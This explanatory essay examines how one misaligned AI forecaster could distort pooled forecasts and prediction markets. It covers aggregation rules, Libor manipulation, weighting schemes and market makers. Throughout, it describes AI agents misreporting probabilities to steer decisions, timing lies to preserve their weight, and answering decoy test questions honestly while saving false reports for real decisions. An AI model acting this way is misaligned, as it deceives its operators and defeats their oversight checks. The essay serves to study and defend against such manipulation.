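# Can one AI agent corrupt the pooled forecasts of many?

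## Pooled AI forecasts and what a misaligned participant could want

A pooled forecast is a single probability that combines the estimates of several forecasters. Governments, firms and investors use one when a decision depends on an uncertain event and no single forecaster deserves full trust. Suppose a transport ministry has to decide this month whether to order trains for a rail line that may not open by the end of 2028. It asks ten AI systems how likely the line is to open in time. Nine do their research and answer 30%. The tenth reaches the same view, but it wants the ministry to order the trains, so it answers 90%. The ministry averages the ten answers and gets 36% instead of the 30% it would have got from ten honest answers. If it had decided to order the trains at anything above 35%, the one false answer would change its decision.

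The ten systems form a *pool*, the set of forecasters whose probabilities are combined into one number. The tenth is a *misaligned agent*, an AI participant pursuing a goal other than the accurate forecast its operators want. It is also a *manipulator*, a human or AI participant who tries to move the pooled number for reasons other than accuracy or ordinary trading profit. A participant can be one without being the other. For example, a campaign donor who buys betting contracts to make a candidate look strong is a manipulator but not an AI. An AI system that copies yesterday's published forecast to save computation is misaligned but isn't trying to move the number. The other nine systems are *honest forecasters* because they report what they believe, even if their 30% estimate turns out to be terrible. The *distortion* is the difference between the pooled number and what it would have been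 without the manipulator, which is six percentage points in the ministry's case.

### Why pool, and how

Averaging helps because forecasters' errors partly cancel. If each forecaster's error has variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of s²(r + (1 − r)/n). Averaging ten forecasts with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance to a tenth of s². If the errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the forecasters read the same news, averaging ten forecasts cuts it only to 55% of s², and adding more forecasters can't bring it below 50%.

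AI forecasters particularly need pooling. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and reports that single runs of a language model are unstable. A run may miss a key article, fix on the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen), or produce an outlier by chance. Many cleverer methods failed to beat a plain mean over many runs.

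Adding forecasters does not always improve a pooled forecast. The forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament in spring 2026 with 173 bots and compared teams of them with ten professional human forecasters on 99 shared questions. A score of zero means parity with the humans, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and teams of thirty or more did clearly worse. The differences among the small teams are mostly noise, but large teams did worse again in the next tournament. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for a team of the top ten bots and −12.08 for a team of all 274. Weak members make a pool less accurate even when nobody is lying. An operator therefore has good reason to pool only a few strong forecasters, which gives each one more influence over the result.

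The simplest way to pool forecasts is with a formula. Metaculus takes the median of its team members' answers to yes-or-no questions and averages their distributions on numerical ones. Anyone can recompute the result, and a member can influence it only through the forecast it submits.

Forecasts can also be pooled through discussion, or by a supervising model that reads what the others wrote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes a system from the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. The AIA Forecaster also has a supervisor agent. In such a design, each member contributes arguments as well as a probability,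 so a persuasive member may have more than its share of influence on the final forecast.

The remaining way is a *prediction market*, a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, one can read the price as a probability of 30%. A trader who thinks the probability is 40% buys, which pushes the price up. Here a participant's influence depends on how much money it is willing to bet.

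Some users pool forecasts in their heads. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the probabilities and reasoning of three commercial AI forecasters (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) alongside those of human experts and the Metaculus community, and readers can weigh them themselves.

### How good AI forecasters are

On ordinary questions about whether something will happen by a given date, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best humans. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

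ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters, reports accuracy on an index. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always answered 50% would score 50. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusual accuracy, score 68.9. When Harford wrote, the best specialised AI system scored 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 68.9% would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

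The comparison is weaker because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. Metaculus avoids this problem by giving humans and bots the same questions in the same season, and it gets similar results. Its bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, and the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from zero. Individually, the humans still have an edge, with four of the ten professionals ahead of every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, a bot was in first place in the interim table for 20 August and AI agents held half of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, though the leaderboard is public.

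There are two reasons for caution about relying on such systems. First, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if, for example, a government adopted some policy, and those are the forecasts that decision-makers most want. Second, no AI forecaster has yet clearly outperformed a good market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 scored worse on market questions than the price they had been given. None beat it once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Alur and colleagues also found that their system did slightly worse than the market consensus, but a blend of the two did better than the consensus alone, so the AI forecasts contained information that the price lacked.

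### AI agents already trade

AI systems can also back their forecasts with money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of six leading models $10,000 in real money to trade on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made trading decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi. On a second exchange, Polymarket, where they could choose freely among markets, they lost 1.1% on average.

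Those models are now out of date, and later systems seem to do far better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, relays a startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is only one person's story, but the founder added, believably, that the result could not be repeated on the same scale because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

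Retail investors can use AI agents too. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers trade Kalshi contracts with them (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). It is unclear how much trading comes from such agents. Bitquery (2026) found that a very small number of wallets did most of the trading on Polymarket over a year, but those wallets need not be run by AI agents, since simple software can trade fast and often without a language model.

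The safeguards address different risks. Zhang and colleagues capped each position at 15% of the account, ruled out borrowing, restricted the models to approved tools and had humans monitor them. They judged the agents' positions too small to move prices materially. Public has its AI turn a customer's request into fixed rules, which run as ordinary code once the customer approves them. This stops an agent from acting on its own, but it doesn't stop a customer from approving rules meant to push a price.

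### Why rewards for accuracy may not be enough

If one forecaster answers 90% and nine answer 30%, the ministry cannot tell from the answers alone whether the outlier is mistaken or lying. A large market purchase at 30 cents is similarly ambiguous. The buyer may have misread the evidence, may know something and hope to profit, or may be willing to lose money to make the price misleading. Losses alone do not identify a manipulator, since all six models in Prediction Arena lost money on Kalshi while trying to profit.

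The standard defence is to pay for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which a forecaster who cares only about the payment does best by reporting its true belief. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, name the Brier score and the logarithmic score as the common choices for forecasts of events. It is easy to see why the Brier score qualifies. A forecaster that believes an event has probability q, and reports p, expects a score of

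q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) reflects the event's uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief.

A forecaster that is merely mistaken has good reason to welcome being scored. *AlphaBet* (2026), which uses proper scoring rules to train forecasting agents, distinguishes an *information gap*, the shortfall in the evidence an agent has gathered, from a *reporting gap*, the difference between what that evidence supports and what the agent reports. Scores give an honest agent's developers a reason to narrow both gaps, and they show a pool's operator which agents to trust less. Markets have a similar effect on traders who want to profit. A trader who pushes a price away from the truth and holds the contracts until they pay out should expect to lose money,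 and the less money the trader has left, the less they can move prices.

A manipulator also gains from moving the pooled forecast. Suppose the ministry pays each forecaster $100 minus $100 times its Brier score. Reporting 90% instead of the 30% it believes costs the tenth system an expected $36. The lie raises the average by six points, and if each point is worth $12 to the liar, it gains $72. In general, let a manipulator that believes q and reports p gain v for each unit by which the pooled probability rises, and let the score cost it k(p − q)². In an average of n forecasters, its net gain is v(p − q)/n − k(p − q)², which is largest when it exaggerates by v/(2kn). With the ministry's numbers that comes to 0.6, the distance from 30% to 90%. Paying more for accuracy or adding forecasters reduces the most profitable exaggeration but does not eliminate it, because the penalty grows with the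 square of the exaggeration, so a small enough one still gains more than it costs. If an AI participant places no value on its score, k is effectively zero and the payment rule does not restrain it.

A badly designed contest can lead forecasters to give false reports even when they have no outside interest in the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the winner of a 2022 competition who admitted to structuring answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. When many questions depend on one election, an entrant who wants first place should answer as if one result were certain. A prize for rank creates this incentive even if the scoring rule is proper.

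An AI forecaster may have an outside interest because its owner does. For example, a vendor's model could be forecasting demand for the vendor's own product. Training may also have left the system with a preference about the decision itself, or someone may have secretly given it an instruction. A forecaster that wants to stall a decision may only need to drag a confident pool back towards 50%. The Astral Codex Ten post argues that AI forecasters have an advantage over market traders because they are not after the user's money and nobody needs to treat them as adversaries. This may well describe the products on sale today, but it would not hold for a misaligned agent. Harford is warier, remarking that predictions "are often an attempt to shape" the future and that very powerful companies control the systems making them.

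### Size, duration and cost

Measures of a manipulator's success include the size of the distortion, in percentage points, and how long it lasts. A useful measure of duration is *reversion*, the share of the distortion that later trades or reports have undone by a given time. If a manipulator pushes a price from 30 to 40 cents and other traders bring it back to 33 within an hour, reversion after an hour is 70%, provided that no real news arrived in between. That condition is the main difficulty in practice, because nobody observes what the price would have been without the manipulator. Experimenters can estimate that price from a comparison group, while researchers studying real markets have to infer it.

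The last quantity is what the manipulator loses, which includes payments, money on trades and possibly standing in later pools. A patient manipulator can limit its loss of standing by forecasting honestly on every question it does not care about. How much a distortion matters also depends on its timing. A ten-point distortion that disappears within an hour is harmless unless the ministry signs the contract during that hour.

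### Has anyone caught an AI forecaster at it?

A brief search of research papers and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no reports of a deployed AI forecaster being caught deliberately misreporting. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because a single wrong forecast proves nothing about motive and the accompanying written reasoning is an imperfect guide. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested the reliability of that reasoning by removing influential evidence from what the models read. In 23% of the high-impact cases, the forecast changed but the stated reasoning did not. An auditor who relied on the explanations would therefore miss some of what drove the forecasts, though this result does not itself suggest deceit.

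Laboratory work shows that language models will misreport when their instructions give them a reason to. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put eight models through a classic economics game in which an adviser knows a number and wants its listener to act as if the number were somewhat higher. Theory predicts that such an adviser will name only a range. The models instead repeatedly stated the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true number. Some models were able to use ranges as the theory predicts. When told how many ranges the theory called for, the strongest reasoning model worked out and stated the right one in 84% to 99% of its messages. The experiment did not test what the models would do when being vague would benefit them.

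In *The Confidence Game* (2026), experimenters told a model its true chance of being right on each task and let it choose what confidence to signal to a user, whose trust it could lose. The model still misstated its confidence in a good share of cases, so ignorance of its own accuracy can't explain the errors. When it played the game badly, it did so because it misjudged how the user would decide. In both experiments, the researchers openly gave the model its incentive. The operator of a real pool would usually not know that a bias existed, or how much to subtract to correct for it.

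## One false report in an average, a median or a weighted pool

An operator who cannot tell which forecaster is biased can still combine the reports in a way that limits the damage any one forecaster can do. A single false report moves the pooled forecast much further under some common rules than under others.

### The plain mean and the mean of log odds

In a plain mean of n reports, changing one report from p to p′ moves the result by (p′ − p)/n. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the shift is at most 1/n, and usually less because the honest report would have been somewhere in between. The ministry's tenth forecaster believes 30%, so it can raise the mean by at most 0.7/10, or seven points. Any report above 80% raises it by more than five points, enough to pass the 35% threshold. In a pool of fourteen or more forecasters who all believe 30%, one false report could not push the mean past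 35%.

Another common rule converts each report to *log odds*, takes the mean and converts it back to a probability. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the rule's advocates have in mind forecasters who are well calibrated (what they call 70% likely happens about 70% of the time) and whose judgments are independent given the outcome. The rule is appealing because it responds to a sincere forecaster's move from 99% to 99.9%, which cuts the chance of being wrong tenfold but hardly changes the plain mean.

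But the log-odds scale is unbounded, so one report can have unlimited influence on the pool. Suppose nine forecasters report 0.2, which is −1.39 in log odds. If the tenth reports 0.999, the pooled probability is 0.36. If it reports 0.999999, the pooled probability is 0.53. The plain mean stays near 0.28 in both cases. A report of exactly 1 moves the log-odds pool to 1, whatever the others report.

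A payment for accuracy may do little to deter the more extreme lie. If the tenth forecaster believes 0.2, a false report adds (p − q)² to its expected Brier penalty, where p is its belief and q its report. That is 0.638 for a report of 0.999 and 0.640 for 0.999999, so the more extreme lie distorts the pool by another 17 points with almost no extra penalty. Under the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the expected added penalty rises from 5.0 to 10.6, so that score suits this kind of pool much better. A simpler defense is for the operator to count every report above 0.99 as 0.99. The lone liar then gets the pool no higher than 0.31, but an honest forecaster with near-proof can't convey it.

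Some pools also *extremise*, meaning that they multiply the pooled log odds by a factor above 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. This makes sense when forecasters each hold a different part of the evidence, because together they should be more confident than any of them is alone. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recounts this as one of two justifications from the earlier literature. But extremising also magnifies the effect of a false report. With nine reports of 50% and a false one of 99.9%, the plain mean is 55%, and doubling its log odds raises it to 60%. The log-odds mean of the same reports is 67%, and doubling its log odds raises it to 80%.

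### Medians and trimming

The median is the middle report, or the average of the middle two. If nine of ten forecasters report 0.2, the median is 0.2 whatever the tenth reports. Statisticians measure this resistance by a rule's *breakdown point*, the smallest share of false reports that can move the result anywhere, whatever the honest reports are. One report is enough for the mean of log odds, but the median takes about half the pool. A single report can't move the plain mean of forecasts arbitrarily far, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The plain mean is still the textbook example of a fragile rule, because one wild measurement can move an average of lengths or prices arbitrarily far.

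The breakdown point covers only complete control of the pooled forecast, but a much smaller shift can lead a ministry to the wrong decision. When honest forecasters disagree, one false report can move the median further than the mean. Suppose four of them report 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. A fifth forecaster can set the median anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, since any report in that range becomes the middle one, but can set the mean only between 0.36 and 0.56.

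The lie that moves the median also carries a small penalty and doesn't stand out. If the fifth forecaster believes 0.2 but reports 0.7, it raises the median by 50 percentage points and incurs an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, and its answer matches one that an honest forecaster gave. To raise the mean as far as possible, from 0.40 to 0.56, it has to report 1 and incur a penalty of 0.64.

When honest reports bunch together, as they often do, the gap in the middle is small and the median is hard to move. The median is vulnerable when a question splits the pool into two camps of similar size. This could easily happen with AI forecasters, for example if half of them find a decisive article and half miss it, or if several are copies of one model. Adding forecasters does not close the gap if the new ones join one camp or the other. Before using a median, an operator can check for such a gap by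 computing how far the median would have moved if any one report had been different. If it could have moved 50 points, the median is a poor summary of the pool even when every report is honest.

Trimming is a compromise between the mean and the median. The operator discards the k lowest and k highest of n reports and averages the rest. With k = 0 this is the plain mean, and with the largest possible k it is the median. A discarded report can still affect the result. If a forecaster moves its report from the bottom of the list to the top, every other report moves down one place. The lowest report that used to count is now discarded, and the lowest of the discarded high reports now counts. The trimmed mean rises by the difference between those two reports, divided by n − 2k.

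### Libor, a trimmed pool that banks manipulated

Every working day for decades, a panel of banks told the British Bankers' Association the rate at which each could borrow from other banks. The association's agent discarded the top and bottom quarters of the answers and averaged the rest to produce the London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on Libor and similar rates, so a bank could profit from nudging them.

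*Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) shows how a discarded submission can still affect a trimmed mean. On 29 June 2012 seven banks submitted three-month rates for the Australian dollar: 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03%. Dropping the lowest and the highest gives an average of 4.004%. If the lowest bank had submitted 4.03% instead of 3.90%, its submission would still have been discarded, but 3.99% would have been dropped as the new lowest and the other 4.03% would have been counted. The rate would have risen to 4.012%, an increase of 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). An untrimmed mean would have risen by 1.9 basis points and the median by 1, from 4.00% to 4.01%, so the trimmed mean was the least affected that day, though only slightly less than the median.

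The same study repeats this exercise for almost 1,900 days between January 2005 and June 2012, on three rates with panels of very different sizes. Each time it raises the lowest answer, or the lowest three, to the level of the highest. The average effects, in basis points, were:

| Rule | Australian dollar Libor (7–8 banks): one bank / three banks | US dollar Libor (16–18 banks): one / three | Euribor (37 or more banks): one / three |
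|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed mean | 1.46 / 3.28 | 0.74 / 1.88 | 0.37 / 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean (the actual rule) | 1.13 / 3.47 | 0.45 / 1.50 | 0.17 / 0.54 |
| Median | 0.98 / 3.82 | 0.27 / 1.14 | 0.08 / 0.27 |
| Random draw from the trimmed list | 1.11 / 3.48 | 0.49 / 1.46 | 0.18 / 0.54 |

The median is the best rule in every panel against a single bank, though a large panel helps more than any change of rule. Against three colluding banks out of seven or eight, the median is the worst rule. If three of seven banks move from the bottom to the top, the median becomes the highest answer from the other four. These figures are estimates of what banks could have done, not what they did. They are also close to the most that one bank could achieve, since a bank whose honest answer is near the middle has less room to move.

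Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to make or lose €68 million for each basis point, so half a basis point was worth €34 million. In 2012 the American futures regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting going back to 2005, and UBS settled for $1.5 billion.

It was nearly impossible to catch a bank from its numbers alone, because honest answers also differed with banks' credit and cash positions, and most banks moved in and out of the trimmed range from day to day. The prosecutors' evidence came instead from messages and phone calls between traders and the colleagues who submitted the rates. Manipulation also became easier during the financial crisis, when the rate mattered most. As banks' answers spread out after June 2007, the average effect of three colluding banks on the US dollar rate rose from 0.16 to 2.15 basis points.

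That last finding should carry over to AI forecasters, because it follows from the arithmetic. Under a trimmed mean or a median, how far a liar can move the result is limited by how much the honest forecasters disagree, so the pool is most vulnerable on hard questions. Very roughly, one bank could move the Australian rate by about a tenth of the usual gap between the highest and lowest answers. In a pool of eight AI systems whose forecasts run from 20% to 60%, a tenth of the gap would be four percentage points.

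No outcome ever showed that a bank's Libor answer was false, because the question was hypothetical and the bank might not have borrowed at all that day. People can eventually check a pool's forecast about a rail line against what happened, but that may be years after the ministry has bought the trains.

### The best rule against adversarial experts

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, derive the best possible rule for a simplified case. Each expert answers only yes or no. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their mistakes may be correlated in any way. Up to k of the n experts are adversaries who know the truth, see everybody's answers and coordinate their lies. The best rule has the smallest *regret* under the worst combination of honest mistakes and lies. Regret is how much more a rule loses on average than an ideal forecaster who sees only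 the honest answers and knows how the mistakes are correlated.

Trimming is optimal if the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. With ten experts, one of them an adversary, and x answers of yes, the best forecast is (x − 1)/8, capped at 0 and 1. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right 80% of the time, the worst-case regret is 0.225, compared with 0.28 for a plain average and 0.20 with no adversary. In this example, one liar in ten does limited harm, and trimming removes more than half of it.

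The optimality holds up to a certain share of adversaries, 37.5% in this example. Beyond that, the operator does best to ignore the experts and always give the same answer. Regret depends on the adversaries' share of the pool, not their number, so doubling the pool helps only if the manipulator controls a smaller share of the new seats than of the old ones. The operator also needs to know k, and Guo and Kong show that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the operator's guess of k.

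When the loss is the squared error, as in the Brier score, the best rule gives less extreme forecasts. In the same example, its forecasts stay between 22.5% and 77.5% even if all ten experts agree, mostly because the honest experts might all have made the same mistake. Ten answers of yes could then be no stronger evidence than one, which would justify a forecast of 80%, and the possibility of a liar lowers that to 77.5%.

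Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a different sample of pictures, and added saboteurs to the group. When the saboteurs always opposed the majority, plain averaging held up against a few of them but got much worse as their number grew, while a simple majority vote stayed close to the optimal rule. When the saboteurs were few and answered at random, plain averaging did better than the rule built for the worst case.

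These results are for experts who answer yes or no. If experts report probabilities instead, the same paper proves that one adversary can do much more damage and make the whole pool useless. Suppose eight forecasters know nothing and report 50%, a ninth has seen the contractor's real schedule and reports 100%, and a tenth lies and reports 0%. The operator would see the same ten numbers if the ninth were the liar and the tenth had seen a schedule that justified 0%. So no formula that uses only the numbers can do better than 50% here. Adding more uninformed honest forecasters doesn't help.

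The proof relies on an extreme case in which one forecaster knows everything and the others know nothing. Guo and Kong also note that, when experts' information is independent given the outcome, worst-case regret approaches the same level in very large pools even without an adversary. I would not conclude from the proof that real pools are hopeless, but it does expose a real drawback of trimming and medians, which discard the informed outlier along with the liar. To tell the two apart, the operator needs information from outside the question, most obviously each forecaster's past accuracy.

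### Weights from past accuracy

Weighting forecasters by their record can improve a pooled forecast even when nobody is lying. Peng and colleagues learned weights for 70 AI forecasters from earlier questions, and in 11 of 16 comparison groups they found a weighted pair of weaker models that matched or beat the group's strongest model. Douven put 254 market questions to 15 models and found that learned weights gave a better Brier score than any single model, the plain mean or the median.

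The simplest scheme starts everyone with equal weight. After each question, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Good forecasters gain influence, much as profitable traders gain money to bet with.

Small differences in accuracy compound quickly. Suppose one agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the actual outcome on each of 20 questions, and the other nine assign 0.6. The agent's weight grows relative to each of the others' by a factor of (0.7/0.6)²⁰, or about 21.8. It ends with 21.8/(21.8 + 9) of the total weight, or 71%. If it then reports 0.95 on the question it cares about and the others report 0.2, the weighted mean is 0.73. With equal weights, the mean would be 0.275. A log-odds pool with the same unequal weights would give 0.84.

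If the event does not happen, the scheme cuts the lying agent's weight from 71% to 13%, and the agent needs another 18 questions at its old advantage to recover. If the event does happen, the agent's weight rises to 92%. Any penalty comes after the decision has been made, so it will not deter an agent that cares only about that decision.

A well-known result guarantees that, with this kind of weighting, a pool of ten never falls more than ln 10, about 2.3, behind its best member in total logarithmic score, over any number of questions. This is because the probability the pool gives to a whole series of outcomes is the average of the probabilities its members gave to that series, so it is at least a tenth of the best member's. But if the event in the example does not happen, the lie leaves the pool's score only about 1.1 worse than that of the rivals' own forecast, so the guarantee can hold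 even when the ministry buys trains it can't use.

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies repeated lying by pairing an honest expert with a malicious one who knows every outcome in advance. The system takes a weighted average of their yes-or-no answers and cuts an expert's weight by a fixed factor after each mistake. If the malicious expert has to fix its whole plan beforehand, lying every time is close to the best it can do. Its weight then shrinks, and in the long run the system is about as accurate as the honest expert alone.

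An adversary can do more damage by watching its own weight. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, analyse a simple strategy of lying while the weight is high and telling the truth after it has dropped. If the honest expert is right 80% of the time and each mistake halves an expert's weight, the malicious expert lies when it holds half the total weight. Once a lie has cut its share to a third, it tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores its share to one half. The system's average error is then 0.227 instead of 0.20. No strategy can push it above 0.36 in the long run.

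Over time, this malicious expert tells the truth in 80% of rounds, so its hit rate matches the honest expert's. An operator who compared their records would see two equally good forecasters, because the harm comes from the timing of the lies. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an adaptive version of the weighting rule resists such an adversary better. Their malicious expert is stronger than any real one in that it always knows the outcome. But it is weaker in that every round counts the same, so it can't save its lies for a decision worth billions.

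### The influence limiter

An operator can let each forecaster do only as much damage as it has earned the right to do, instead of giving more weight to accurate forecasters. Resnick and Sami describe an algorithm of this kind, the *influence limiter*, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They designed it for websites that recommend films, books or articles, where sellers create fake accounts to praise their own products.

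The algorithm takes ratings one at a time and records how each changes the prediction for a given user. When that user later rates the item, the algorithm calculates whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. It keeps a running balance of these effects for each rater, starting from a small allowance of c/n. On the next item, it limits each rater's influence so that the worst possible harm is no greater than the rater's balance. A rater can therefore never do more net harm than its starting allowance, and an attacker with n identities can never do more than c in total. Unlike a median, the algorithm doesn't need a majority of honest participants.

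The same idea would work for a pool of forecasters that report in turn. If harm is measured as the increase in squared error, it can be at most 1 on any question. An operator who will tolerate total harm of 0.1 from ten identities can give each newcomer a starting allowance of 0.01, which lets it move the pooled forecast only 1% of the way towards its own report. If an honest newcomer's full report would cut the squared error by 0.05 on every question, and the operator adds that improvement multiplied by the newcomer's current influence to its allowance, the allowance grows by 5% a question. The newcomer then needs about 95 questions to reach full influence, roughly as many as Metaculus used in its spring comparison with professionals.

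The drawback is the 95-question wait, during which the pool mostly ignores a good forecaster that is still building up its balance. Each tenfold cut in the tolerated harm adds about 47 questions to the wait. Resnick and Sami prove more generally that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of the order of log(n/c), and that no system with the same protection can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case. An informed newcomer and a lucky guesser look alike until both have a long record, so any rule that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the newcomer's. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, a system that is safe against it must discard everything that honest raters contribute, so an operator who wants this protection has to control who can join the pool.

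Even then, the limiter bounds net harm over all questions, so an agent that has earned a large balance on routine questions can use it to do harm on one that matters. Resnick and Sami explicitly limit net damage, rather than the damage on any single item, because this lets good raters gain influence. They contrast their method with a voting rule by Wagman and Conitzer, which sets a fixed cap on how far each participant can shift the result. For a one-off decision, a fixed cap may be better, even though it wastes more of what the best forecasters know. Alternatively, the operator could measure harm in money, so that a balance earned on low-stakes questions would not cover a high-stakes one. That requires assigning a monetary value to each question, which may also help a manipulator choose a target.

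The limiter accounts only for a report's immediate effect on the prediction, but a false report may also mislead later forecasters. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater threat in recommender systems than in markets, because an attacker can often predict exactly how the recommender's algorithm will react. A later proposal, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, limits the damage from each malicious user in a community whose members decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case damage per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions. This bound is useful against a long series of small losses but, again, is of little use against one large loss.

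### Why a good record may not predict honesty

Past scores can mislead an operator even about skill. Douven's models were trained on data up to different dates, so some may have learned the answers to older questions. Across his main set of questions, the large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small ones. On questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, the gap shrank to 8.9%. Weights based on old questions therefore partly reflect memory, which doesn't help a model make forecasts about a rail line that hasn't opened yet.

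Honesty is harder to infer than skill. Suppose two agents are equally skilled, but one always reports what it believes and the other does so except when a forecast affects train orders. They produce the same record on questions that have nothing to do with trains. Good answers to those questions raise either agent's weight in the pool, but both agents are equally likely to give them, so no number of them should change the operator's opinion about which agent it has.

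Records would be more informative if they included questions the selective liar also cared about. The ministry could ask about many rail lines, including some whose orders it had already settled, and look for agents that were too optimistic about all of them. This works only if the agent can't tell these decoys from the line still being decided. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, so an agent might answer honestly about the decoys and save its false report for the real decision.

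## How one trader moves a market price and who moves it back

Anyone who thinks a market price is wrong can bet against it, and if they are right, they take money from whoever made it wrong. This is the usual reason for expecting markets to resist manipulation, and it means the market's operator does not have to decide which forecaster to trust. But it works only if the reward for correcting a false price is large enough and somebody can collect it.

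### An automated market maker, step by step

Suppose the transport ministry opens a market on its rail line and runs it with an *automated market maker*, a program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula. The best-known formula is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. It was already the standard choice by 2010, when Chen and Pennock surveyed the field in *Designing Markets for Prediction*.

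The program sells Yes shares, which pay $1 if the line opens in time, and No shares, which pay $1 if it does not. If traders hold q₁ Yes shares and q₂ No shares, the program computes

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

A trade costs whatever it adds to C. The price of a Yes share is e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)), so it lies between 0 and 1 and rises as traders buy Yes. The constant b sets the market's *liquidity*, which is how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount.

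In a market with b = 100 where nobody has traded yet, the price is 0.5 and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A manipulator must buy 100 ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.7 Yes shares to raise the price to 0.7. That raises C to 120.4, so the shares cost $51.1, or about 60 cents each. If the true probability is 50%, they are worth $42.4 on average, and the manipulator expects to lose $8.7.

In general, pushing the price from the true probability p to a false one r costs an expected

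b [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))].

The part in brackets is the *relative entropy* between p and r, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is also the expected penalty for a false report under the logarithmic score. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which anyone may replace the current forecast with their own and be paid according to its score, provided they pay the previous forecaster according to the old forecast's score.

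A second trader, who knows that the true probability is 50%, then buys 84.7 No shares for $33.6, which brings the price back to 0.5. Those shares are also worth $42.4 on average, so the second trader expects to gain $8.7, exactly what the manipulator expects to lose. The market maker has taken in $84.7 from the two trades and will pay out $84.7 whatever happens to the rail line. The second trader could correct the price without identifying the manipulator or proving bad intent.

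The operator can make manipulation more expensive by raising b, but this also raises the amount the operator can lose. A market maker that starts at 50% can lose up to b ln 2, which is $69 in the example. To raise the expected cost of the same 20-point push to $87,000, the ministry would have to set b to one million and risk losing $693,000.

Hanson shows that the market maker's total payout depends only on the first and last prices, however many trades come between them. A manipulator can therefore buy its 84.7 shares, wait for the ministry to read the price, and sell them back for the full $51.1 if nobody else has traded. Trading fees aside, the manipulator can lose money only if somebody corrects the price or it holds the shares to the end.

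### How a manipulator could improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that the possibility of manipulation can even make prices more accurate on average. They start from economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading, in which one trader knows what an asset is worth and others, called *noise traders*, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value.

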